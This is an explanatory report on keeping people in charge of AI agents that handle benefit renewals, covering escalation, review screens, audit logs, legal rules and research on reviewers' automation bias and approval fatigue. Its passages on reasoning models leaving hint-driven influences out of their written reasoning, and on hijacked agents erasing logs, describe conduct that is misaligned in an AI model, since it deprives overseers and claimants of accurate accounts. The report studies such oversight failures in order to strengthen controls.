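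If nobody on the list answers, Sato's recommended last resort is to "suspend" the case until someone intervenes. In a benefits office, a programmer could easily take that to mean suspending payments. The rule should specify that only the agent's work stops.

### Fewer officials and longer letters

All of this assumes that the office has enough officials. Rudolf Rojas, the IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 and blamed a lack of both staff and contract support. According to Will, Rojas would let agents run without a person only if an agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a strong buffer zone to protect them. Those conditions limit the damage that a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but they do not help anyone find out whether the $900 was old wages.

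Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, who wants to keep humans in the loop, compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". This is a good argument that an agency cannot pass responsibility to its software, but the agency still needs people to review the cases that the software escalates.

If two of the five officials in the invented office left, the other three would have 360 hours a month. The 1,500 cases that must always go to an official take 375 hours, so the office would fall behind no matter what confidence threshold it set. It would have to hire people, spend less time on each case or get the law changed.

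Demand may rise as well. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which requests to a public service became more numerous or more complex and a credible source attributed the change to AI. Government officials made that attribution in 58 of the cases. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. In nearly all the cases, people used language models to write text and submitted it themselves, rather than agents filing claims on their own.

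The study does not show that AI caused the increases. Some began before ChatGPT was released in 2022, and the researchers included a case only if an official or another reputable source had publicly linked it to AI. That rule probably also made them miss cases nobody had noticed. They judge the strain on services so far to be moderate.

The invented office is partly protected from a rise in work because it has 10,000 renewals a month no matter how easy letters become to write. But the agent must escalate a case if the claimant disputes the amount or reports something the form does not ask about, and a chatbot makes both easier. If escalations rose by 55%, officials would get 2,790 cases a month, 390 more than they could handle, and the backlog would grow by that number each month.

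Longer submissions could have a similar effect without any increase in cases. Schmitz and colleagues found greater complexity in 90% of their cases and greater numbers in 60%. Some letters to the German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. If the average review in the invented office took 20 minutes instead of 15, the same 1,800 cases would fill all 600 hours.

Governments have responded to 56% of these surges. In about a quarter of the 84 cases they introduced AI tools, and in 17% they made applying harder, such as by blocking some internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to work quickly but warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Charging for benefit applications is also illegal in many places. A better first step for the invented office would be a form with a question for each common change, such as back pay, and a box for anything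 else. Officials could review the answers faster than they could read a long letter, and some claimants might report facts for the first time that entitle them to more.

### What the official should see

When letters get longer, agencies may want to show officials only a summary. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses AI to summarise asylum interviews and search for information about applicants' countries. The ministry estimates that AI could save up to an hour per case, according to EIN, a British immigration law information service. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, notes that 23% of caseworkers in the Home Office's evaluation lacked full confidence in the tools' outputs. That figure doesn't measure how many summaries were wrong. EIN also describes a legal opinion that using these tools may breach duties of procedural fairness.

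A summary is most dangerous when it leaves out the fact that matters. If the agent writes that "income rose by 64% in May", the statement is correct, but an official who reads nothing else will never learn about the old wages. The screen should therefore show the documents themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests listing each claim the reviewer must establish and attaching something that could prove it false. An explanation counts as evidence only if it makes such a check possible. For this claimant, the list might read:

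- The tax record shows $2,300 for May, with a link to the entry.
- The claimant says that $900 of this was old wages, with the letter open at the right page.
- No payslip or employer's statement confirms this.
- Nothing in the file shows whether June's income returned to $1,400.

The screen should also show the rule that triggered the escalation, here the ban on automatic renewal after a change in income. Otherwise the official might spend 15 minutes checking the claimant's address. The screen should explain in words what the agent is unsure about, because the official can't tell from "82% confident" that the missing fact is whether the extra income will continue.

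Sato's protocol covers some of this. The request must include the trigger, the action the agent wants to take, its confidence and the actions available after approval. Nobody who passes the request on may shorten or edit it. However, much of the content comes from the agent's own account of its goal and reasoning, and Sato intends the summary of where the case stands to let officials decide without the full record. A summary may be enough for a hotel booking, but an official deciding on a benefit needs access to the full record.

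Officials also need to see alternatives. A screen that shows only "End benefit: yes or no?" leaves out the option of asking the employer. When a request offers a choice, Sato requires two to five options in random or alphabetical order, each with a plain statement of what would happen and whether anyone could undo it. Sato also bans words such as "unfortunately". The official in this case might see "Ask for proof", "End", "Reduce" and "Renew".

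The protocol still lets the program mark one option as recommended, which could influence the official more than the order of the options does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* would require reviewers to give an independent judgement, or to answer a specific question about the evidence, before they see the agent's recommendation. The office could ask the official whether the May increase is likely to last before showing that the agent proposes ending the benefit. This takes time, so it makes most sense where the decision involves judgement. Experiments are needed to test whether it helps officials catch errors. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture leaves the design of the review screen unsolved and cannot ensure that the official thinks carefully about a case.

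### Who has to give reasons?

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

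Both features favour acceptance. If an official has 15 minutes for a case and explaining a disagreement takes five, the explanation uses a third of the time. An official with a backlog may well accept a doubtful recommendation to save those minutes. The shorter period for changing an acceptance then makes a mistake harder to correct.

The Home Office refused to tell Privacy International exactly which decisions the tool makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled that the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret to protect immigration controls. Privacy International took its objections to the same regulator in August 2025, in *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The documents that the group describes show how the tool works, but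 not how often officials accept a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected.

An agency can legitimately ask officials why they disagree with an agent, because the answers can reveal faults in the agent. But if an official agrees with an agent's proposal to end a benefit, the claimant is owed reasons. The duty to explain should depend on what happens to the claimant, not on whether the official disagreed with the agent. The invented office could ask officials for a short reason in every case, naming the document that settled it. At two minutes per case, this would take 60 hours a month and raise the load from 75% to 85%.

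Sato's protocol has a similar imbalance. Officials must always explain why they shut down an agent's session, but they have to explain why they approved an action only in medicine, aviation and nuclear power. An agency that adopted the protocol for benefits would have to add its own rule requiring reasons for approvals.

### Approving one exact action

Suppose the official phones the old employer, confirms that the $900 was back pay and decides to renew the benefit. Sato's protocol lets an official approve the agent's proposal, approve it with conditions, order a different action, defer, or end the session. None of these overrides the agency's rules, because the control program checks the action again after the official answers. The agent still may not renew a benefit after a change in income, so the official has to do it directly.

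When software carries out a decision, the official's approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. Blycha and colleagues call this a "committed act specification", and their software executes only the act the official approved. If an official approves ending someone's benefit from 1 July, the software cannot end it from 1 May and demand two months' money back. The researchers are still running simulations of their architecture and have not yet published results.

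In Sato's protocol, the official's signature covers the request number, the official's identity, the answer and the time, but not the action. Anyone who relies on the approval must also check a separate signature on the original request, which shows what the number refers to. The program rejects any attempt to reuse an approval. An agency should also cancel an approval if the facts change before the software acts on it. If a new payslip arrives while the official is reading the file, the official should see it and decide again.

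Approval by chat message is weaker. Blycha and colleagues argue that its legal effect is uncertain because the message may not show whether the sender had authority, and people can later edit or delete it. The message may also be ambiguous. If an official types "fine" under three proposals, it is unclear which, if any, the official approved.

Officials may also want to save time by approving a class of cases at once. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine operations if they are narrow, easy to withdraw and unavailable for higher-risk actions. The invented office might let an official approve one standard reminder letter for all claimants who have not sent a payslip. It should not let an official approve renewals for everyone with "one-off back pay", because the agent would have to judge whether each payment was a one-off.

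## What must the audit log record?

Suppose the official renewed the benefit of the claimant who received $900 in old wages. A year later, the office's auditors decide that the $900 should have counted as income, and the office asks the claimant to repay money. Several people now need to know what happened in June. They will turn to the audit log, the protected record of what the agent and the officials did, what information they used, and what authority they acted under.

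### Four uses of a log

A security investigator who suspects a stolen login needs to know which account changed the award, when, and from which computer. A log can record all of that without recording why the official accepted the claimant's explanation.

The agent's supervisor needs the log to show why the agent escalated the case, what it proposed and which rules it was using. The supervisor also needs entries for the 8,200 renewals that the agent settled alone, because any missed escalations are among them.

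The claimant needs to know which facts the official accepted, which rule the official applied and, if the decision went against the claimant, why. Nobody outside the office can understand a decision from hundreds of lines about database calls.

A court may need all of this, plus reason to believe it. An explanation that the official writes only after the appeal arrives may be clear enough to satisfy the claimant, but a judge can fairly ask whether the official had those reasons when making the decision. The judge may also ask whether the official had the power to decide and whether anyone has edited the record since.

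The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It would instead expect a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger and escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### A sample entry

The log entry for this renewal might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
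|---|---|
| Case and times | Renewal 4471, escalated 12 June at 09:14, decided 17 June at 10:42 |
| Inputs | Tax record showing $2,300 for May; the claimant's letter about $900 of old wages; the $1,400 income on which the office last set the award |
| Versions | The exact model, prompt and tools; the renewal rules in force since 1 April |
| Tool calls | Fetched the file, fetched the tax record, compared incomes, each with its result and the permission check's answer |
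| Rules that fired | Rule 7, income has changed; rule 5, the claimant reported something the form does not ask about |
| Agent's proposal | End the benefit from 1 July |
| What the official saw | A saved copy of the screen, with the options in the order shown, and a list of the documents the official opened |
| Decision | Renew at the present $600 a month |
| Reasons | "Old employer confirmed by phone that the $900 was back pay. Other income unchanged." |
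| Time spent | 21 minutes, including a 6-minute phone call |
| Decider | The official's name and post, and the delegation that gave the power to renew, with its dates |

Surapani and colleagues list similar contents for an agent's log, including the instruction behind each action, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the rule that matched. Their list includes whether someone approved the action but not what that person saw. In a benefits office, a record of what the official saw helps establish who is at fault. If the claimant's letter never appeared on the screen, the fault lies with whoever designed the screen. If it appeared and the official did not open it, the fault may lie with the official, or with a manager who allowed too little time.

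Each entry should also lead back to a person. Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap", in which every step has a valid login but nobody can connect the final action to a task that a human authorised. They cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor everywhere they used agents. When the agent settles a renewal alone, no official decides that case, so the log should name the person who approved the rules.

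A digital signature on the decision proves only that somebody used the official's key, not that the official understood what would follow. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography will not solve this problem.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

An attacker who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. The agent should therefore be unable to edit the log, and a separate program, such as the one that checks permissions, should write it. The office can also link the entries in a hash chain, which makes later changes visible.

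A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

To build the chain, the program computes the hash of the first entry and copies it into the second entry. It then computes the hash of the second entry, including the copied code, and puts the result into the third. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries before it:

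hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. The codes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent escalates the case | none | 4f2a |
| 2 | Official opens the claimant's letter | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| 3 | Official renews at $600 | 91c7 | d03e |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to hide that the official opened the letter. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets b65d, but entry 3 still contains 91c7, so the auditor knows that something has changed.

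A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every later hash. The office should therefore send the latest hash each evening to an outside body, such as the state auditor. If someone then rewrites an older entry, the chain will no longer match the auditor's copy. Entries made since the last hash was sent can still be changed without detection.

The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a technician changes an award directly in the database, bypassing the logging program, the chain stays intact. The office can look for such gaps by comparing the log with another system. If the payments database contains 8,205 automatic renewals and the log only 8,200, five are missing from the log.

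The chain also does not show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. An official who never phoned the employer could type that the employer had confirmed the back pay, and the chain would preserve the false statement. It would also preserve a wrong figure from the tax office. To catch these errors, someone has to check the entry against outside evidence, such as telephone records or the employer's accounts.

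### Can a model's written reasoning serve as the reason?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Experiments show that this text often leaves out what influenced the answer, so a log that stores it as the reason for the agent's proposal may be incomplete, even if the text reads well.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in the prompts, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the figure was 53.9% across the models. In the benefits office, a claimant might write, "Your colleague already told me I qualify." That sentence could sway the agent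 without appearing in its reasoning.

By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. An office that stored only the final answers would therefore lose most of the acknowledgments. These rates are approximate, because Young found that three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

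A different experiment tested whether the written steps affect the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, and made it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy maths problems and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so it can't have been relying on that step.

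Routine renewals are probably more like the easy problems than the hard ones. If so, the written reasoning would be least informative for most of the office's work. Jia and Mu point out that even on hard tasks, evidence that the text influences the answer does not prove that it describes the model's internal computation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes "silent error corrections", in which a model fixes a mistake internally without changing the written explanation.

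None of these experiments involved benefit decisions. Jia and Mu used small, older models, and the strongest current models may do better. Young acknowledges that some researchers argue written reasoning can help people spot bad behaviour, even if it is an imperfect account of how the model reached its answer. The office could therefore keep the text, labelled as the model's output, to help engineers investigate problems, but should not send it to claimants as the reason for a decision.

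Staff can better find out what influenced the agent by running the case again with one thing changed. If the agent no longer proposes ending the benefit once staff correct May's income to $1,400, the income figure mattered. Staff should run each version several times, because a model's answers can vary. This works only if the office has saved the inputs and can still use the same model version. Its contract should therefore require the supplier to keep old versions available for as long as claimants can appeal.

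Rules in ordinary code are much easier to explain. If rule 7 compares two incomes and stops the renewal because they differ, the rule and the two figures are the actual reason for the escalation.

### What the American logging rules require

US federal agencies work under memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), issued in May. It is a cybersecurity policy meant to help agencies detect intruders and investigate what they did. It replaced a 2021 memorandum that required agencies to keep vast amounts of data, which proved unworkable for most of them. Federal News Network reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed the 2023 deadline for reaching the third level of the old scheme.

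Under the new baseline, logs must be searchable for six months, so that security staff can use them immediately. They must be retrievable for a year, though they may first have to be restored from an archive. The memorandum also grades each system by maturity level. The table gives its requirements for storing logs.

| Level | How long logs must last | How the agency must protect them |
|---|---|---|
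| 1 | Retrievable for 6 months | Store them |
| 2 | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypt them in storage |
| 3 | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Also encrypt them in transit and hash them regularly |
| 4 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Also restrict access to the moment of need and require two approvals to retire logs |

The levels do not fully match the baseline. Agencies must reach level 3 within 320 days after the cyber security agency CISA publishes a reference design, but only level 4 includes the six months of searchable logs that the baseline requires of every agency. Following the baseline is safer.

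The memorandum requires logs that let an agency determine who carried out an operation, which records they opened, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's access rights changed. It does not require the logs to record the reasons behind a decision or what an official saw. An agency could therefore reach level 4 and still be unable to explain to a claimant why it ended a benefit.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

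The European Commission's *Article 12*, the Act's logging rule, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, where the log must identify, among other things, the people who verified a match. It does not specify what the logs of a system that assesses benefits must contain.

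Article 19 requires a system's maker to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Both articles require longer retention where the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. An agency that rents its agent from a supplier should specify in the contract who holds which logs, because each party is responsible only for the logs it controls.

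Like Article 14, these articles will apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027, a date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation generally exempts systems already in service by then until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and that it covers quality management. An agency that buys an agent now therefore has to work out for itself what an adequate log contains.

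### How long to keep the log

In the invented dispute, the office asked for its money back a year after the renewal. If it had deleted its log after 12 months, it would have met M-26-14's minimum for security logs but could no longer show why the official renewed the benefit.

M-26-14 states that agencies that meet its minimum must still follow their records schedules, which set how long to keep each type of record. US federal agencies may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and states have their own rules. Federal regulations require states to keep food benefit programme records for at least three years. The office should keep the entry that explains a decision for as long as it keeps the claimant's file, or longer if an appeal is pending. It can delete network addresses and similar details sooner, if the security rules allow.

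Public-records laws may also entitle journalists, campaigners and claimants to ask for parts of the log. In *Agentic AI and Public Records* (Dale, 2026), the signature company Docusign advises states to set retention periods for agents' logs and decide in advance how to redact them for records requests. Docusign sells products for this market, but the advice is sensible. If names, addresses and reasons are in separate fields, staff can remove the private details without rereading the whole log.

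People must also be able to find the right entry. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for American state and local agencies, makes an "accessible audit trail" one of its four principles. A simple test is to pick an old case at random each month and see whether someone who did not handle it can work out what happened from the log.

### Privacy, cost and surveillance

A complete log is also dangerous. It can bring together a claimant's income, health and family circumstances, which makes it attractive to thieves. It can also reveal where someone lives. For example, a claimant who has fled a violent partner may be keeping her new address secret. If the agent copies that address into the log every time it reads her file, anyone with access to the log can find her.

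The log should therefore point to sensitive documents instead of copying them, and the office should let staff see only the parts they need. Keeping personal data outside the log also makes it possible to delete that data later. Removing an address from a hash chain would break the chain, but the office can store the address elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. It should add a random code to the address before hashing it, because someone could otherwise hash every address in town and look for a match. When the office later deletes the address and the random code, the chain remains intact and the hash no longer reveals the address. The office must still keep any document it needs to justify the decision.

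Log volume is a smaller problem for this office than for a large one. If each renewal involves 20 tool calls, 10,000 renewals produce 200,000 entries a month, mostly short text. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. That saves money, but if the agent has mistakenly classed a case as low-risk, the detail needed to discover the mistake is lost. The office should at least keep the inputs, versions, rule results and outcome for every renewal. If it needs to cut more, it could start with the model's reasoning text from routine cases.

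The log also records how the five officials work. Recording that someone approved a termination after 20 seconds protects claimants, but managers could use the same figures to push everyone to work faster. Officials would also soon learn to leave cases open to make their reviews look longer. M-26-14 requires federal agencies to look for unusual behaviour by users, so some monitoring is unavoidable, but the office does not need to record every keystroke. The time spent and the documents opened are enough to identify decisions worth questioning, and a manager should read the case before drawing conclusions about the official. In the EU, Article 26 will require employers to tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

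### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

Britain's Post Office scandal shows the danger of trusting computer records too readily. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. It held the sub-postmasters who ran them responsible for shortfalls that Horizon reported. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

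In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once.

The law of evidence had made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that the computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters could seldom produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the information about faults, and the Post Office failed to disclose much of it.

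A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it would have preserved each false shortfall as Horizon first recorded it. The sub-postmasters needed records of the system's known bugs and repairs, and a list of who could alter the accounts.

The benefits office could put a claimant in the same position. Suppose a claimant says she uploaded a payslip on 3 June, but the log has no record of it. The office might conclude that she is lying, but the upload page may have failed before it recorded anything. The office should keep a history of faults and software changes alongside the log, and give the claimant the relevant part even if she doesn't ask for it. It should also have to show that the upload page was working that day, because she has no way to prove that it failed.

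## Do officials catch the errors that are escalated to them?

An audit log can show that an official opened a claimant's letter and spent 21 minutes on the case, but not whether the official would have noticed a mistake in the agent's proposal. Suppose the invented agent proposes the wrong decision in 180 of the 1,800 cases it escalates each month. If officials catch nine in ten of these errors, 18 claimants still get a wrong decision. If they catch one in ten, 162 do, and the office has spent 450 hours on reviews that made little difference.

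Most research on this question concerns risk scores and other simple predictions. Studies of people who supervise agents are newer and mostly involve programmers.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. The argument has four steps:

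1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. That condition protects the public only if the overseer can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.
3. In most studies, people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed systems look safe, and it moves the blame for their errors from the leaders who chose them to the staff who use them.

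The survey supports the first step well. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that overseers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

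The third step is the most contested. Green cites research on London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and believed that about three times as many were correct as really were. American judges err in the opposite direction, often detaining defendants whom a risk score recommends releasing, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Both groups were free to disagree with the algorithm, but this did not help. Green adds that the job is close to impossible, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to check the predictions.

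For the fourth step, Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, who had investigated badly but had not chosen the system. The chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time.

Green does not want algorithms to run without people. Green proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it, and that the public or an elected body approve the justification. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests. The last column of the table applies this proposal to the invented office.

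| Discretion needed | Trust the algorithm has earned | Who should decide | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Mainly or only the algorithm | Renewing when two official income figures match |
| Little | Low | Mainly or only people | Reading the income on a blurred payslip |
| Much | High | Mainly or only people | Judging hardship with the help of a well-tested forecast |
| Much | Low | Only people | Deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for a late reply |

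In the two middle rows, the algorithm is allowed to help only if experiments show that people decide better with it. Green would test this first on members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring its staff, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers similarly call for EU law to require such tests. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) questions some of the same assumptions, including that people and machines work better together.

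How much Green's evidence should worry an agency depends on whether the alternative is an official working alone or an algorithm working alone. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's support, and Green accepts that advice can do this. But *Human oversight of AI*, In-Mind's overview of the psychology, reports that human involvement tends to make an AI's results less accurate where the AI is better than the experts. An official with an algorithm may therefore do better than an official alone and worse than the algorithm alone. When the law reserves a decision for an official, the comparison with an official working alone matters more.

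Oversight can also have purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that it can serve fairness, in which the article includes accountability and empathy. A claimant may want to deal with a person who can listen and answer for the result, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a good reply to Green only if the official actually makes the decision.

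### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

The best evidence against Green's third step comes from Allegheny County, where hotline screeners use a 1-to-20 risk score for families when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, a technical fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong data, such as zeros in place of a family's records, so some screeners saw the wrong score.

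*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 in which the screener had a real choice. The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more families with high scores and fewer with low ones.

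The tool marked the families with the highest risk for investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. They investigated 66% of all marked families, but only 57% of those whose correct score would not have led to a mark, so they had evidently noticed something that the score did not reflect. Still, they investigated more than half of the wrongly marked families, though some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since the score is only one part of the decision.

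Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The social workers' decisions are stronger evidence that screeners chose well than agreement with the corrected score, which is also only a prediction.

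De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. The screeners had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, where the data was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study looked back at past decisions, so it cannot separate these causes. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and screeners could discover the fault by opening the file. If the county's records had been wrong, the screeners and the tool would probably have made the same mistake.

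### Too much trust or too little?

Researchers distinguish automation bias from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the later experiments confirmed this.

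The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm again made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect may fade.

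The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professional reviewers would stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well an applicant they had chosen had performed.

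About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from an AI that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of AI they had.

The professionals followed both AIs at the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

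Although the professionals rejected much of the AI's advice, its bias still affected their choice of applicants. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and also became biased against Italians. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared, but bias by nationality remained.

In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions were right. Officials in the invented office might not find out either, since a claimant who gets the wrong amount may not notice.

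*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found aversion to AI advice, in samples from the US military academy at West Point and from the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 3.9% in one sample and 9.0% in the other. In both samples, rejecting correct advice was more common than this. The experiment did not test whether participants would notice something the AI had failed to mention.

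### What does a low override rate mean?

An agency seldom knows the right answer in every case, so it may judge its reviewers by their override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the official does not follow the machine's proposal. A very low rate can look like proof that reviewers are not checking the proposals.

Poland's job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported that clerks changed the assigned profile in fewer than one case in 100. But in an official evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, explains that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Clerks may therefore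 have left profiles alone even when they disagreed with them. A clerk could also have influenced the profile earlier, when choosing among the 22 permitted answers to a question about the person's main obstacle to work, and the override rate would not include that.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Professionals make the final assessment, which seems to match the tool's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. This agreement may be reasonable. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts, that prison officials think well of it, and that it tends to be more lenient than they are. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of RisCanvi and another Spanish risk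 tool, argues that such systems weaken officials' ability to decide. The study relies on legal, technical and institutional documents, so it does not measure how many errors officials miss.

The override rate cannot settle this disagreement, as a hypothetical example of two offices shows. Each office has 1,800 escalated cases a month, and the example assumes for simplicity that officials never change a correct proposal.

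| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 36 | 360 |
| Errors that officials catch | 36 | 36 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Claimants who get a wrong decision | 0 | 324 |

To tell the offices apart, someone has to establish the right answer in at least a sample of cases.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. The American judges who detained people against a tool's advice had a high rate, and an official who distrusted every proposal would too. Some European guidance treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. Green objects that an algorithm that needs many overrides is a bad one, which the agency should improve or stop using. A target for overrides could also push officials to change correct decisions.

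The rate also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. In Allegheny County, screeners departed from the recommendation for 34% of the marked families even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Other staff may not bother, especially with a tool like the Home Office's, where officials must give reasons only when they reject a recommendation.

### How people supervise agents

The largest published data on approving agents' actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, by default it asked users before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, this figure on its own doesn't show whether users catch errors, because most commands are safe and users should approve them.

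Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

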